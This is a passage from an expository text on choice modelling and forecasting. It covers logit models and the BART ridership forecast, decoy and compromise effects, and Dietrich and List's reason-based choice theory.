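More flexible models do not always predict better. *Mobility Behaviour of Immigrants in Canada* (2026), a study of travel choices that drew on satellite-positioning records, reports that plain logit predicted 82.0 per cent of recorded choices correctly and mixed logit 79.9 per cent. Mixed logit probably did worse because its predictions used the population's average weights, which leaves out the variation the model is meant to capture. A forecaster who knows nothing about a new traveller's own weights may have little choice but to use those average weights or to average her predictions over everybody's weights.

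The red-bus problem seems to explain only part of the error in the BART forecast. Plain logit overestimated the combined share of buses and BART by 37 per cent. Train also fitted a two-step model, in which people first choose between driving alone, sharing a car and public transport, and then choose a particular bus or train. This cut the excess to 22 per cent. Train thought the improvement too small for the independence assumption to be the main cause, though it did remove about two-fifths of the error. Both repairs keep the weights the same when the menu changes, so neither covers a third option that alters how much people care about price or quality.

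### What a new option hides

Train traced most of the error in the forecast for walking to BART to the constant. The team had no data from which to estimate a constant for a railway, so it used the ones for buses. It applied the constant for reaching a bus by car to reaching BART by car, and the constant for walking to a bus to the other two ways of reaching BART, including walking. When Train fitted a new model to the choices people made in 1975, the constant for walking to BART was significantly lower than the one for walking to a bus, which meant that something missing from the list of properties put people off walking to BART.

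He also checked whether the weights had shifted. A minute of walking or waiting might have counted differently for BART than for the bus, because many BART stations stood among car parks, which are less pleasant to walk through than streets, and passengers could usually wait for the train indoors. He found no significant difference in these weights or in the weight on riding time, but with only about 43 BART riders in the sample, he could easily have missed one.

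Part of the error came from how the team calculated walking times for 1975. They took a plan of the 1980 bus network and deleted the lines that did not exist yet, but did not lengthen the walks to the remaining stops. The average walk to a bus was 1.78 times as long in the earlier data as in the later data, although the bus service had hardly changed. This would make buses look too attractive, but it does not explain the missing walkers to BART, because planners knew fairly well where the stations would be.

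In his 1978 paper, McFadden treats constants as a sign of ignorance. A traveller's utility depends on what the journey is like, not on whether a planner labels it "bus" or "train", so a complete list of the journey's properties would make the constants unnecessary. Without that list, a constant fitted to buses averages the effects of their unknown properties, and McFadden warns that it is not guaranteed to hold in a new situation.

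One way to learn about a new option is to ask people what they would do. McFadden came to think that well-designed hypothetical choices let economists forecast demand for innovative products much better. *Stated choice for transportation demand management models* tested this on commuters. Predictions from stated choices came within 1 per cent of the number who changed how they travelled, while predictions from past behaviour came within 10 per cent. This is thin evidence, since all the commuters worked at the same place. People may also respond less sharply to price and time in a questionnaire than on real trips, so modellers multiply V by a scale factor when they fit the answers. With a factor of 0.5, an option whose V is higher by 2 is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as the other in the questionnaire, compared with 7.4 times as likely on real trips.

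Modellers estimate the factor by comparing answers with real choices, which do not exist for a new option. Even when real choices exist, the estimate can depend heavily on the samples used. The Canadian study had about 14,500 recorded trips and only 622 hypothetical answers, and the answers looked very noisy in its first estimate. When the researchers kept only the trips that had prompted a hypothetical question, the factor rose to 0.491. Much of the apparent noise had come from the imbalance between the two samples.

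### Whether the weights hold elsewhere

A property's weight depends on which other properties are in the model. In McFadden's simple model, the 771 commuters valued a minute in any vehicle at 49 per cent of their wage. In the longer model, which was fitted to the same people but added some properties and separated others, they valued a minute on a bus at 91 per cent and a minute in a car at 227 per cent. A forecaster who uses one weight from a published model without the rest of its properties may therefore be using a meaningless number.

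In 1976 Robert Lucas made a broader argument about relying on past patterns, directed at the models governments used to plan economic policy. People's decisions depend partly on what they expect, and a change of policy changes what they expect, so patterns in their past behaviour may not hold once a policy is based on them. The usual example is the old statistical link between high inflation and low unemployment. If a government tries to reduce unemployment by raising inflation, workers and firms come to expect the inflation, and the link weakens.

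McFadden's method partly meets this objection. A commuter's dislike of walking is more likely to stay the same after a railway opens than the number of trips between two zones is. But his longer model takes the number of cars per driver as given and puts a large weight on it. Suppose a household with two drivers and two cars comes to trust the trains and sells one car. Cars per driver fall from 1 to 0.5, which lowers V for driving alone by 2.5 and cuts the odds of driving alone rather than walking to a bus by a factor of about 12. The forecast may then be wrong even if the weights are stable, because the railway has changed one of the model's inputs. The household's decision also depends on whether it expects the trains to keep running, which the model doesn't include.

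Researchers have tried to transfer travel models from one city to another since the 1970s. *An Early Stopping Bayesian Data Assimilation Approach for Mixed-Logit Estimation* (2021) distinguishes four things that might transfer: the underlying theory of behaviour, the structure of the model, the list of properties, and the values of the weights. Each requires a stronger assumption about the new city than the one before. In 1975 Richards and Ben-Akiva argued that a model that truly captured behaviour should predict for other populations and places without any adjustment to its weights. The BART model did not meet that standard even within its own region, although the error came mainly from a constant.

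*Spatiotemporal Heterogeneity of AI-Driven Traffic Flow Patterns and Land Use Interaction* (2026) tested how well models of traffic flows, which do not represent individual choices, transfer between cities. It measured success by R², the share of the variation in traffic that a model accounts for. Models moved between Turkish cities reached at least 0.78, and models moved between Nordic cities at least 0.87, but a model moved from Istanbul to Copenhagen reached only 0.63. Similar cities presumably share many unmeasured factors, so omitting those factors does little harm when a model is moved between them. BART's planners had no similar railway in the region whose constant they could borrow.

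## A third option that reverses a choice: models in which the menu changes the weights

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, compared students' choices between two products with and without a third product that almost nobody wanted. Adding the third product changed how often the students chose each of the other two, in a way that neither the logit model nor its repairs can reproduce.

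### The attraction and compromise effects

In one of their problems, a six-pack of beer costs $1.80 and has a quality rating of 50 out of 100, while another costs $2.60 and has a rating of 70, so neither is better in both respects. A third costs $1.80 and has a rating of 40. The first dominates the third, meaning that it is at least as good in both respects and better in one. The second does not dominate the third, because it costs more. Researchers call the third option the decoy, the option that dominates it the target, and the other the competitor. The attraction effect is a rise in the target's share of choices when the decoy is added to the menu.

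The 153 students chose among beers, cars, restaurants, lotteries, television sets and film. Different groups saw the decoy in different positions, so each product was the target for some groups and the competitor for others. On average the decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points. The rise was 16 points for television sets and 13 for cars, but only 2 for lotteries. One car's share rose from 44 to 66 per cent. Students chose the decoy about 2 per cent of the time.

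The effect was weaker when the researchers followed individuals. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again with the decoys removed. The target's share was 56 per cent with the decoy and 53 per cent without it. Of the 109 choices that switched between target and competitor, 69 went in the predicted direction. Predicting that everyone would stick to their earlier choice would have been right 78 per cent of the time. Huber and colleagues thought that some students had repeated their earlier answers, which would hide part of the effect.

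In 1989 the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson added the compromise effect, in which people choose an option more often when it becomes the middle one. If the third beer costs $3.40 and has a rating of 90, the $2.60 beer is a compromise between a cheaper beer and a better one. Simonson explained both effects by supposing that people who are unsure what they want pick the option they have the best reasons for.

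### Regularity

The attraction effect violates regularity, the condition that adding an option to a menu cannot raise the probability of choosing any option already there. In symbols, if menu S is part of menu T and *x* is in S, then P(*x* from S) ≥ P(*x* from T). Regularity is the probabilistic counterpart of contraction consistency. Sen's dinner guest violates it too, since adding a second apple raises the probability that she takes an apple from 0 to 1.

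Regularity is much weaker than independence from irrelevant alternatives. Adding the red bus violates independence but not regularity, because it takes more riders from the blue bus than from the car without adding riders to either. Regularity holds in any model where each person has a utility for every option that does not depend on the menu, and chooses the option with the highest utility. In such a model, a new option can displace someone's favourite, but it cannot make another existing option her favourite. Nested, mixed and plain logit are all models of this kind, so dividing the population more finely will not produce an attraction effect. Duncan Luce wrote in 1977 that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not refuted.

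### Adding comparisons to an option's own value

Tversky and Simonson (1993), in *Context-Dependent Preferences*, proposed that an option's value has two parts. One is a weighted sum of its properties, where the weights can depend on options the person has met in the past. The other comes from comparing the option with everything else on the present menu:

V(*x*) = (weighted sum of *x*'s properties) + θ × [R(*x*, *y*) + R(*x*, *z*) + …].

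R(*x*, *y*) is *x*'s total advantage over *y* divided by the sum of its advantages and disadvantages. Disadvantages count for more than advantages of the same size, and large disadvantages count for disproportionately more. The number θ sets how much the comparisons matter. If it is zero, the present menu has no influence.

Suppose a shopper values a 40-cent step in price and a 10-point step in quality equally, so that the $1.80 and $2.60 beers have the same weighted sum. Each beer then has a two-step advantage over the other and a two-step disadvantage. If a disadvantage of *d* steps counts as *d*², each beer's disadvantage counts as four, and each scores 2/(2 + 4) = 0.33.

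When the decoy is added at $1.80 with a rating of 40, the target scores 1 because it has an advantage over the decoy and no disadvantage. The $2.60 beer is three steps better than the decoy in quality and two steps worse in price, so it scores 3/(3 + 4) = 0.43. The target now leads the $2.60 beer by 0.57θ, although neither beer's price or rating has changed.

If the third beer costs $3.40 and has a rating of 90, the comparisons add up to 0.67 for the middle beer and 0.53 for each of the others. The middle beer gains because it has only moderate disadvantages, while each extreme has a four-step disadvantage against the other extreme.

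The model can be applied to options nobody has seen, since it needs only their properties. But Tversky and Simonson gave no procedure for estimating it from choices, so a modeller has to pick the weights and the penalty for disadvantages by hand. *Pairwise Attribute Normalization* (2019) offers a simpler formula, whose basic version has no parameters to estimate. It compares each option with every other on each property by dividing the option's level by the sum of the two levels. With the levels that Huber and colleagues used to design their beers, the target scores 2.10 and the competitor 2.09 when the decoy is present, and the middle beer also comes out ahead in the compromise case. Because the formula uses ratios, its results depend on where each scale starts.

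### Learning the menu's influence from data

*Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) describes a model that estimates such effects from records of choices. The model assigns each ordered pair of options (*x*, *z*) a number for how much the presence of *z* raises or lowers the value of *x*. An option's value on a menu is the sum of its numbers for the other options there, and the logit formula turns these values into probabilities. The bridging assumption is that the effects of several options add up.

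For Ruth's ten drinks, this model has 89 free numbers, compared with 9 for plain logit and 4,097 for a model that places no restrictions on how menus are related. It still needs data from menus of different sizes, because Seshadri and colleagues prove that menus of a single size can never determine its numbers. For example, if three options have shares of 80, 10 and 10 per cent when offered together, logit implies that the leader will get 89 per cent when offered with only one of the others, while the pairwise model allows any share, including 11 per cent.

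They tested it on 5,029 commuting choices from the San Francisco Bay Area, where McFadden had tested his models. The data clearly violated independence from irrelevant alternatives, and the new model predicted the choices they had held back better than plain or mixed logit did. But it would have been no use for forecasting BART, because its numbers belong to particular options. An eleventh drink on Ruth's menu would add 20 unknown numbers, one in each direction for each of the ten drinks she already knows.

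Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, attach the menu's influence to properties instead. In their linear context logit, the weight on each property is a base weight plus an adjustment that depends on the menu's average properties:

weights on menu C = θ + A × (average properties of the options on C).

Here θ is a list of base weights, and A is a table of how much the average level of each property changes the weight on each property. With two properties there are six numbers to estimate, however many beers there are. In principle, the choice probabilities from three menus of three beers can determine all six, if the beers and the menus' averages differ enough.

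We can apply this to the beers by measuring cheapness and quality in steps from a beer that costs $2.20 and has a rating of 60. The target is then (+1, −1) and the competitor (−1, +1). Suppose both base weights are 3, and each weight rises by 0.3 for every one-step rise in the menu's average on that property. With only these two beers on the menu, both averages are zero, so both weights are 3 and each beer gets half of the choices. Adding the decoy at (+1, −2) raises average cheapness by a third of a step and lowers average quality by two-thirds, so the weights become 3.1 and 2.8. The target then gets 62 per cent of the choices, the competitor 34 and the decoy 4, whereas plain logit would give them 49, 49 and 2.

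The model can make this prediction even if nobody has seen the decoy before. It also predicts different effects for different decoys, which we can compare with results for the four positions that Huber and colleagues tried. The measured gains in the table are averages over all six products. The leads come from the made-up numbers above, with θ = 1 for Tversky and Simonson, so only their order within a column is meaningful.

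| Third beer | Measured gain in target's share (points) | Target's lead, Tversky and Simonson | Target's lead, linear context logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.80, rating 40 | 13 | 0.57 | 0.6 |
| $1.80, rating 30 | 13 | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| $2.20, rating 40 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| $2.20, rating 50 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.2 |

The linear context logit gets most of the order right but implies that the decoy rated 30 should work better than the one rated 40. The decoy rated 30 did not work better, which led Huber and colleagues to doubt that decoys work simply by widening the range of quality and so making a 20-point gap look small. The Tversky and Simonson example handles that case better but reverses the last two rows, though the experiment was too small to establish which of those two decoys was more effective.

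The linear context logit does worse with the compromise effect. If the third beer costs $3.40 and has a rating of 90, the made-up weights give it 72 per cent of the choices and the middle beer only 22 per cent. Other weights would not help, because the middle beer lies exactly halfway between the other two and all three share the same weights. Its value is therefore always the average of theirs, and it can never be the favourite. Tomlinson and Benson acknowledge that the compromise effect depends on how several options relate to each other, which their model does not capture.

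They fitted the model to seven datasets of surveys and hotel bookings and found significant effects in four. In one survey, 5,000 people each ranked ten kinds of sushi drawn at random from a hundred, and people who saw oilier selections disliked oiliness more. Because the selections were random, the menu probably caused the difference. But allowing for this effect did not improve predictions of the choices they had held back for testing.

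Predictions improved significantly in only two of the seven datasets, one of hotel bookings and one of choices between hypothetical cars. In both, the menus partly reflected what people already wanted. The car model implied that seeing more trucks makes people like trucks more. Tomlinson and Benson found that the survey's designers had offered more trucks to people who said they planned to buy one. A forecaster who used this model to predict choices from randomly selected cars would expect an effect that may not exist.

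### When the effect appears

The attraction effect also occurs outside shopping. Trueblood and colleagues (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, found it in a simple perceptual task, along with the compromise effect and the similarity effect, in which an option loses share to a close substitute. The size of the attraction effect varies a good deal. Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993), in *Antecedents of the Attraction Effect*, explained much of the variation for beer, cars and television sets with seven variables, including how much people knew about the product, how similar the decoy was to the target and how popular they thought the decoy was.

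Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, questioned whether the effect matters outside such experiments. Someone buying a television usually looks at the screens in the shop rather than choosing between "quality 7.3, $390" and "quality 8.8, $610". The effect typically disappeared when people tasted the drinks they were choosing between, and even when a photograph replaced the number for a hotel room's quality. Frederick and his colleagues knew of only five studies that had found it with less artificial descriptions. They suggested that tastes and pictures do not support the comparisons that produce the effect.

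Huber, Payne and Puto replied that we should not expect the effect when people already have firm preferences or cannot easily see which option dominates which. This defence is reasonable, and they had already warned in their 1982 paper that dominance would be harder to notice in more complex choices. But these limits make the effect much less useful for forecasting, since shoppers often know what they like and rarely see products described by just two numbers. They had also called for field tests in that paper, such as adding a decoy coat to a shop's range and recording sales.

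Yang and Lynn also reported failures to reproduce the effect in 2014. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less* lists their work among several failed replications of context effects. It proposes that the menu influences what people say they would pay less than it influences which option they choose. If so, a forecaster might do better to ask people what they would pay, though she would then have to predict their choices from their answers.

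Later evidence suggests that the effect does not depend on numbers. Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, first repeated an older experiment on gambles, using 150 students. A typical problem offered a 40 per cent chance of $25, a 40 per cent chance of $22 and a 30 per cent chance of $33. The $22 gamble was a decoy, dominated by the $25 gamble. A paired problem kept the two main gambles but used a decoy dominated by the $33 gamble. Hao and Lewis then turned the gambles into rescue plans after a natural disaster, keeping the same numbers, and found almost the same pattern. Further experiments used dilemmas in which some properties had no numbers. The effect appeared there too, but its strength varied, partly because people ranked the properties differently, so an option that one person saw as dominated was not dominated for another.

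These dilemmas were written descriptions, so their results do not contradict those with tasted drinks. Most people also did not reverse their choices. In the original gambling experiment, reversals occurred in roughly 15 to 20 per cent of the paired problems. A forecaster predicting one person's choice would usually do better to assume it will stay the same, even though the decoy shifts the average.

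### What a third option can tell the chooser

In the models so far, the menu changes how much an option is worth to the person. Andrew Howes and colleagues argued in 2016 that a decoy could reverse the choices of someone whose preferences never change. De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues set out the model in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities* (2024). The chooser doesn't know exactly how much each option is worth to her. She has an estimate of each option's value, which contains random error, and she can compare the options on each property, though she occasionally gets wrong which is higher. She combines the estimates and comparisons and takes the option with the highest expected value.

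A simplified case shows why the decoy matters. Suppose a shopper does not know the values of three beers, which are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Each has an expected value of 0.5. She then notices that the first beer is better than the third, which is the decoy. She learns much less from comparing the second beer with the third, because the second is of higher quality but more expensive. The first beer's expected value rises to 0.67 while the second's stays at 0.5, so she should choose the first. If she could calculate the values exactly, she would learn nothing new from the comparison and the decoy would have no effect.

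She can see the prices and ratings, but she doesn't know how many quality points 80 cents is worth to her. A serious worry is that the experimenter chose where to put the decoy, so its position is no evidence that the target is better. Her inference from the menu is useful only if menus in ordinary life do provide such evidence. In the gambling experiments, a wrong inference would barely reduce expected winnings, because they are almost the same for the two main gambles.

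Srivastava and Schrater (2012), in *Rational inference of relative preferences*, explain context effects in a similar way, using a numerical version of Luce and Raiffa's restaurant example. Their diner's experience favours salmon over steak by 0.7 to 0.3 in cheap restaurants and steak over salmon by the same margin in good ones. If he thinks the restaurant is cheap with probability *p*, salmon scores 0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*), and he switches to steak once *p* falls below a half. Seeing frogs' legs on the menu can lower *p* that far. *Extending Compromise Effect Models* describes a related account of the compromise effect, in which shoppers know how their tastes compare with other people's better than they know what quality they want. Someone who thinks her tastes are average may take the middle beer because she assumes that the range on offer reflects what other people buy.

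De Peuter and colleagues compared a fast approximation of Howes's model with the linear context logit on four sets of human choices. Howes's model predicted new choices better than the logit for hotels and rental properties, but worse for judgements of which of two voting districts was more compact. There was no clear difference for cars. A combination of the two models did best on rental properties and voting districts, and tied with Howes's model for best on hotels.

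The voting districts provide a more direct test of whether the utilities a model infers carry over to a new task. Small groups of people had separately ranked six larger sets of districts. De Peuter and colleagues fitted each model to the choices between pairs, used its underlying utilities to rank the larger sets, and measured agreement with people's rankings on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. Ordinary logit scored 0.16, the linear context logit 0.29 and Howes's model 0.62, even though the linear context logit had predicted the pairwise choices better than Howes's model. This suggests that a forecaster who wants to predict choices from unfamiliar menus should not choose a model only by how well it predicts choices from familiar ones, although six sets of districts are not many, and judging compactness is different from wanting something.

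### Different predictions for the same shop

Suppose a shop adds the $1.80 beer with a rating of 40, and its customers have drunk the other two beers for years. A linear context logit fitted to students' answers predicts the same shift towards the target as in the experiment, unless the modeller lets familiarity affect the weights too. Howes's model predicts a smaller shift, because these customers have better estimates of what each beer is worth to them. The model could explain the results for tasted drinks in the same way, or on the assumption that two tastes are harder to compare than two ratings.

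The models also predict different sales after the shop withdraws the decoy. If the present menu sets the weights, sales of the target should return to their old level at once. If customers learned something about the target from the comparison, those who remember it may keep buying that beer. But Tversky and Simonson's model also allows for a lasting effect, because past options can influence its weights. Sales after the withdrawal would therefore not be enough to show which explanation is right.

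The shop could tell customers that it had picked the $3.40 beer at random. This changes neither the beers' properties nor the menu's averages, so models that use only those would predict the same choices. But if shoppers learn from the range on offer, they would have less reason to take the middle beer, and the compromise effect should shrink.

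## Choosing fruit for reasons: predicting from the properties a person cares about

In the decoy models, the menu changes how much a shopper cares about price or quality. A context can also affect a choice by making an option rude or the chooser hungry. Dietrich and List's 2016 theory of reason-based choice covers these cases too, and includes explicit rules for predicting choices in contexts nobody has observed.

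The theory is partly a response to a complaint by the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez. Buchak (2009), in a review of his book *Decision Theory and Rationality*, summarises his argument that if preferences are nothing more than what choices reveal, decision theory cannot restrict what a person does in a novel situation and is of limited use for prediction. Dietrich and List contrast choice theory with astronomy, where a comet's past path is used to predict its future path. They say that choice theorists often treat the choice function as both what they have observed and what they are predicting.

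### Four guests and a fruit basket

Dietrich and List's main example extends Sen's story of the polite guest. Four guests choose from a basket of apples, bananas, chocolate-covered pears and perhaps other fruit, in three sizes.

- Bonnie always takes one of the largest fruits.
- Pauline avoids taking the last fruit of its kind and picks the largest of the rest. If every fruit is the last of its kind, she takes the largest.
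- Coco doesn't mind which fruit he gets unless there is chocolate in the basket. The smell of chocolate makes him hungry, and he takes the largest fruit.
- William chooses like Pauline when there is no chocolate. The smell of chocolate makes him lose his inhibitions, and he chooses like Bonnie.

Only Bonnie's choices fit a ranking of the fruits themselves. Dietrich and List explain all four guests' choices by giving each guest a "reasons structure", which consists of a function M and a fundamental preference. M assigns to each context K the properties the person cares about there, called the motivationally salient properties. The fundamental preference is a single ranking of bundles of properties that stays the same in every context.

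The person perceives each option as the set of its properties that matter in the context, and chooses the option whose set ranks highest. If P(*x*, K) is the set of all the properties that option *x* has in context K, the person perceives *x* as P(*x*, K) ∩ M(K).

Pauline cares about size and politeness in every context, and she ranks the bundles as follows:

{big, polite} > {medium, polite} > {small, polite} > {big} > {medium} > {small}.

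Suppose the basket holds two small apples and one big banana. Taking an apple is polite because another apple remains, so Pauline sees each apple as {small, polite} and the banana as {big}. She takes an apple. Forty pieces of fruit can make more than a trillion different baskets, but a forecaster who knows how Pauline ranks these six bundles can predict her choice from any of those baskets.

William has the same ranking as Pauline. If someone adds a small chocolate-covered pear to the basket, politeness drops out of M(K). He then perceives the apples as {small} and the banana as {big}, and takes the banana.

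A modeller cannot change M from one context to the next at will. Under the theory, if two contexts have the same context properties, the same properties must matter in both. To claim that William is polite on Monday and greedy on Tuesday, the modeller has to name a difference between the two contexts.

### Two ways for a context to matter

Dietrich and List sort properties by what they depend on. An option property, such as being big, belongs to a fruit whatever else is in the basket. A context property, such as the presence of chocolate or background music, is the same for every fruit in the basket. A relational property, such as being polite to take, depends on both the fruit and the context, so the same apple can be polite to take from one basket and rude to take from another.

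A person's motivation is context-related if she cares about any relational or context property. It is context-variant if the set of properties she cares about changes from one context to another.

| Guest | What the guest cares about | Context-related? | Context-variant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnie | Size | No | No |
| Pauline | Size and politeness | Yes | No |
| Coco | Size if there is chocolate, otherwise nothing | No | Yes |
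| William | Size, and also politeness if there is no chocolate | Yes | Yes |

Pauline always wants the same things, but the basket affects which fruits provide them. The chocolate affects whether Coco cares about properties of the fruits that he might care about, but it doesn't change those properties. Dietrich and List suggest that context-variance often explains behaviour that economists regard as less than fully rational, such as responding to the wording of a question, and that context-relatedness often explains more sophisticated behaviour, such as following a norm.

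To predict Pauline's choice from a new basket, a forecaster has to know how each fruit relates to the others, whereas predicting Coco's choice requires knowing what triggers his interest in size. Coco may never have noticed that trigger himself.

### Three predictors and one set of baskets

Suppose a forecaster has watched William choose from three baskets, with no music playing.

- From two small apples and a big banana, he took an apple.
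- From the same fruit plus a small chocolate-covered pear, he took the banana.
- From a big apple and a medium banana, he took the apple.

She lists five properties that might matter: size, kind of fruit, politeness, the presence of chocolate and the presence of music. She explains the three choices with the reasons structure described above. Dietrich and List define three rules for extending such an explanation to new contexts, and the rules differ in how closely a new context must resemble the old ones.

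| New basket | Cautious | Semi-courageous | Courageous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two other small apples and another big banana | An apple | An apple | An apple |
| Two small figs and a big mango | No prediction | A fig | A fig |
| Two small figs and a big mango, with music | No prediction | No prediction | A fig |

The cautious predictor makes a prediction about a new basket only if that basket offers the same full bundles of properties as an observed one, including properties William doesn't care about. It can therefore make predictions about a fresh delivery of apples and bananas, but not about figs and mangoes, because the kind of fruit is on the forecaster's list of properties and no observed bundle includes being a fig.

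The semi-courageous predictor makes a prediction only when the new context has the same context properties as some observed context and the options, as William perceives them, match those in some observed context. The figs and the mango meet both conditions. As in two of the observed baskets, there is no chocolate and no music, so size and politeness matter. William perceives each fig as {small, polite}, as he did the apples, and the mango as {big}, as he did the banana.

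The basket with music fails the first of these requirements, because no observed basket came with music. The courageous predictor relaxes the requirement so that the new context only has to match an observed one in its causally relevant context properties, meaning those whose presence or absence affects which properties matter. In the forecaster's explanation, only chocolate has this effect. She therefore treats the basket with music like the same basket without it, and predicts a fig.

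Even the courageous predictor makes no prediction for some baskets of familiar sizes. If the mango is medium, William perceives the options as {small, polite} and {medium}, and no observed basket offered that pair. Dietrich and List mention a broader rule that makes a prediction whenever some bundle in the basket ranks at least as high as all the others. The forecaster has seen {small, polite} beat {big}, and {big} beat {medium}. If she assumes the ranking is transitive, she can use this rule to predict a fig. The general theory places no restrictions on the ranking, so transitivity is an extra assumption.

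McFadden's model of commuters uses a weighted sum, which gives a value to any new mixture of fare, riding time and walking time. Dietrich and List's theory instead ranks whole bundles of properties. Ten yes-or-no properties make 1,024 bundles, and the theory gives no rule for inferring how William ranks some of them from how he ranks the others. A weighted sum of the same properties needs only ten weights. Ranking bundles can represent people whom a weighted sum cannot, such as someone who likes fruit to be big only if it is also ripe, but it gives less basis for predicting choices when familiar properties come in a new combination.

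Dietrich and List also describe an intermediate possibility, in which the person goes down a checklist. She compares the options on one property at a time, starting with the most important, and moves to the next only if they tie. The order of the checklist determines the ranking of all 1,024 bundles. A forecaster who can justify this assumption can predict choices between new combinations, provided that the person cares about the same properties as before.

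### When the predictions are accurate

Dietrich and List prove a theorem giving a sufficient condition for each predictor to be right about every context it covers. The theorem starts with a reasons structure that explains all the observed choices.

- The cautious predictor is accurate if some reasons structure explains all of the person's choices, observed and unobserved. This need not be the structure the forecaster found.
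- The semi-courageous predictor is accurate if the forecaster's own structure can be extended to explain all the choices, with the same ranking and without changing which properties matter in the observed contexts.
- The courageous predictor is accurate if there is an extension of this kind in which no further context property is causally relevant.

The proof for the cautious predictor starts with a new basket that offers the same full bundles as an observed one. The two baskets have the same context properties, because these are part of every bundle. The same properties must then matter in both baskets, so William perceives the same options. If one ranking governs all his choices, he will choose the same bundle from the new basket as he did from the observed one.

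These conditions are precise statements of bridging assumptions. They concern choices that nobody has seen, so the forecaster's observations can support them but not establish them. Even the cautious predictor assumes that nothing outside her list of properties makes a difference. If music matters to William and she left it off the list, she will treat a basket with music as a repeat of one without it.

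A narrow set of observations threatens each condition in a different way. A forecaster who has seen only a few choices can easily find a reasons structure that fits them, so finding one is weak evidence that some reasons structure fits William's choices in general.

She may also have missed a property that matters. Suppose every fruit she has seen him consider was ripe. Ripeness made no difference to those choices, so she leaves it off her list of the properties he cares about. A new basket holds two small ripe figs and three big unripe mangoes. Taking any of them is polite, so if she has seen him prefer {big, polite} to {small, polite}, the semi-courageous predictor predicts that he will take a mango. That prediction is wrong if he dislikes unripe fruit. The cautious predictor makes no prediction here, because an unripe fruit is a new bundle.

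Dietrich and List use luxury goods to illustrate the danger for the courageous predictor. If none of the observed contexts offered luxury goods, the predictor cannot tell from the reasons structure how their presence might change the person's motivation. For example, a shopper might compare wines by price in ordinary supermarkets but start to care about prestige when there is vintage champagne on the shelf. She might then choose a different wine even among the ordinary bottles. The courageous predictor would treat the champagne as irrelevant only because its presence had never varied.

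Payment for giving blood may be a real example. In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List refer to Richard Titmuss's comparison of unpaid donation in Britain with paid donation in the United States. They suggest that when people focus heavily on the money an act brings, they may lose sight of its benefit to others. A forecaster who had observed only unpaid donors would have no evidence about whether payment has this effect.

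Dietrich and List say that observing a large, representative set of contexts reduces these risks, for example a sizeable random sample from all the contexts the forecaster wants to predict. This is good advice for a supermarket chain that plans to change its displays, but it helps much less with a railway that does not exist yet, because no sample of present journeys includes trips on it.

### Equivalent explanations with different predictions

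Several reasons structures can fit the same choices. Dietrich and List prove that every reasons structure is behaviourally equivalent to one in which the same properties always matter, meaning that both yield the same choices in the contexts they cover.

For example, two explanations fit every choice Coco makes. The natural one is that chocolate makes him care about size. The other is that he always cares about both size and whether the basket contains chocolate. On this second explanation, he ranks {big, chocolate} above {medium, chocolate}, and {medium, chocolate} above {small, chocolate}, but treats {big}, {medium} and {small} as equally good. Here "chocolate" is a property of every fruit in a basket that contains some chocolate.

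The same method works for anyone. The modeller adds all the context properties to the things the person always cares about, so that each bundle includes the properties of its context. In the original structure, those properties determined which other properties mattered, so the new ranking can order two bundles with the same context properties just as the original structure did. It never has to order bundles with different context properties, because the person never chooses between options from different contexts.

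This resembles the option-menu pairs that make any choice consistent, and it has a similar drawback. Suppose William's next basket holds a big mango, a medium fig and a medium chocolate-covered pear. In the original explanation, the forecaster knows from the second observed basket that only size matters to William when there is chocolate, and from the third that he ranks {big} above {medium}. The semi-courageous predictor combines these facts and predicts that he will take the mango. In the rewritten explanation, the choice is between {big, chocolate} and {medium, chocolate}. William has never faced that choice, and his choices without chocolate are no longer evidence about it, so none of the three predictors makes a prediction for this basket.

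In the most extreme case, every property on the list matters in every context, so the courageous predictor makes predictions only for the contexts that the cautious one does. Evidence from one context can inform predictions about another only if the forecaster is willing to say that some differences between them don't matter.

### Finding the properties that matter

The modeller must first list the candidate properties. Dietrich and List compare this to choosing the variables for a statistical regression, where the list should be generous but not unlimited. For yoghurt, it might include flavour and fat content, but not whether the label has an even number of letters. Whether the theory can be tested depends on this list. If size is the only property listed, the theory is refuted when someone takes a big apple but refuses an equally big banana. No choice could refute the theory if the list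 included a separate property for every option in every context.

In *Reason-Based Rationalization*, an earlier version of the theory, Dietrich and List (2013) propose narrowing the list by looking at choices. A person who picks the larger of two T-shirts may have picked it because it is blue, so to show that size matters, the modeller needs T-shirts that differ as little as possible in other respects. Choices can also show indirectly that size matters. Suppose a shop sells only large T-shirts on some days and only small ones on others, and the person picks the darkest shirt on large days and the lightest on small days. Size then matters to her even though she has never chosen between sizes, unless something else about those days explains the difference.

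The comparisons must also come from contexts with the same context properties. If someone chooses moisturiser over sunscreen on a cloudy day, that choice does not show whether she cares about protection from ultraviolet light when it is sunny.

This method fails when two properties always go together. In another of Dietrich and List's examples, every experienced candidate in an election is old and every inexperienced one is young. A voter who picks an experienced candidate may value experience or dislike youth. Both explanations fit every past election, but they lead to opposite predictions if a 45-year-old with 22 years in politics stands against a 60-year-old newcomer. The method counts both properties as mattering, so if the voter picks an experienced candidate in one election and a young one in the next, the resulting model would have to rank old, experienced candidates both above and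 below young, inexperienced ones. A simpler model, in which only experience matters in one election and only youth in the other, fits both votes.

Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, turns this into a more general criticism. Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, but the coffee always comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. A model in which only the colour of the cup matters predicts your choice correctly. Schwarz objects that Dietrich and List give no informative account of what it is for a property to matter. If they say that a property matters when it is the person's reason for her preference, their theory takes reasons for granted and cannot explain them.

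For prediction, the cups are a practical problem more than a conceptual one. Someone can serve the tea in a red cup and see what happens. But forecasters often have to predict a choice because nobody can arrange it in advance, as with an election between new kinds of candidate.

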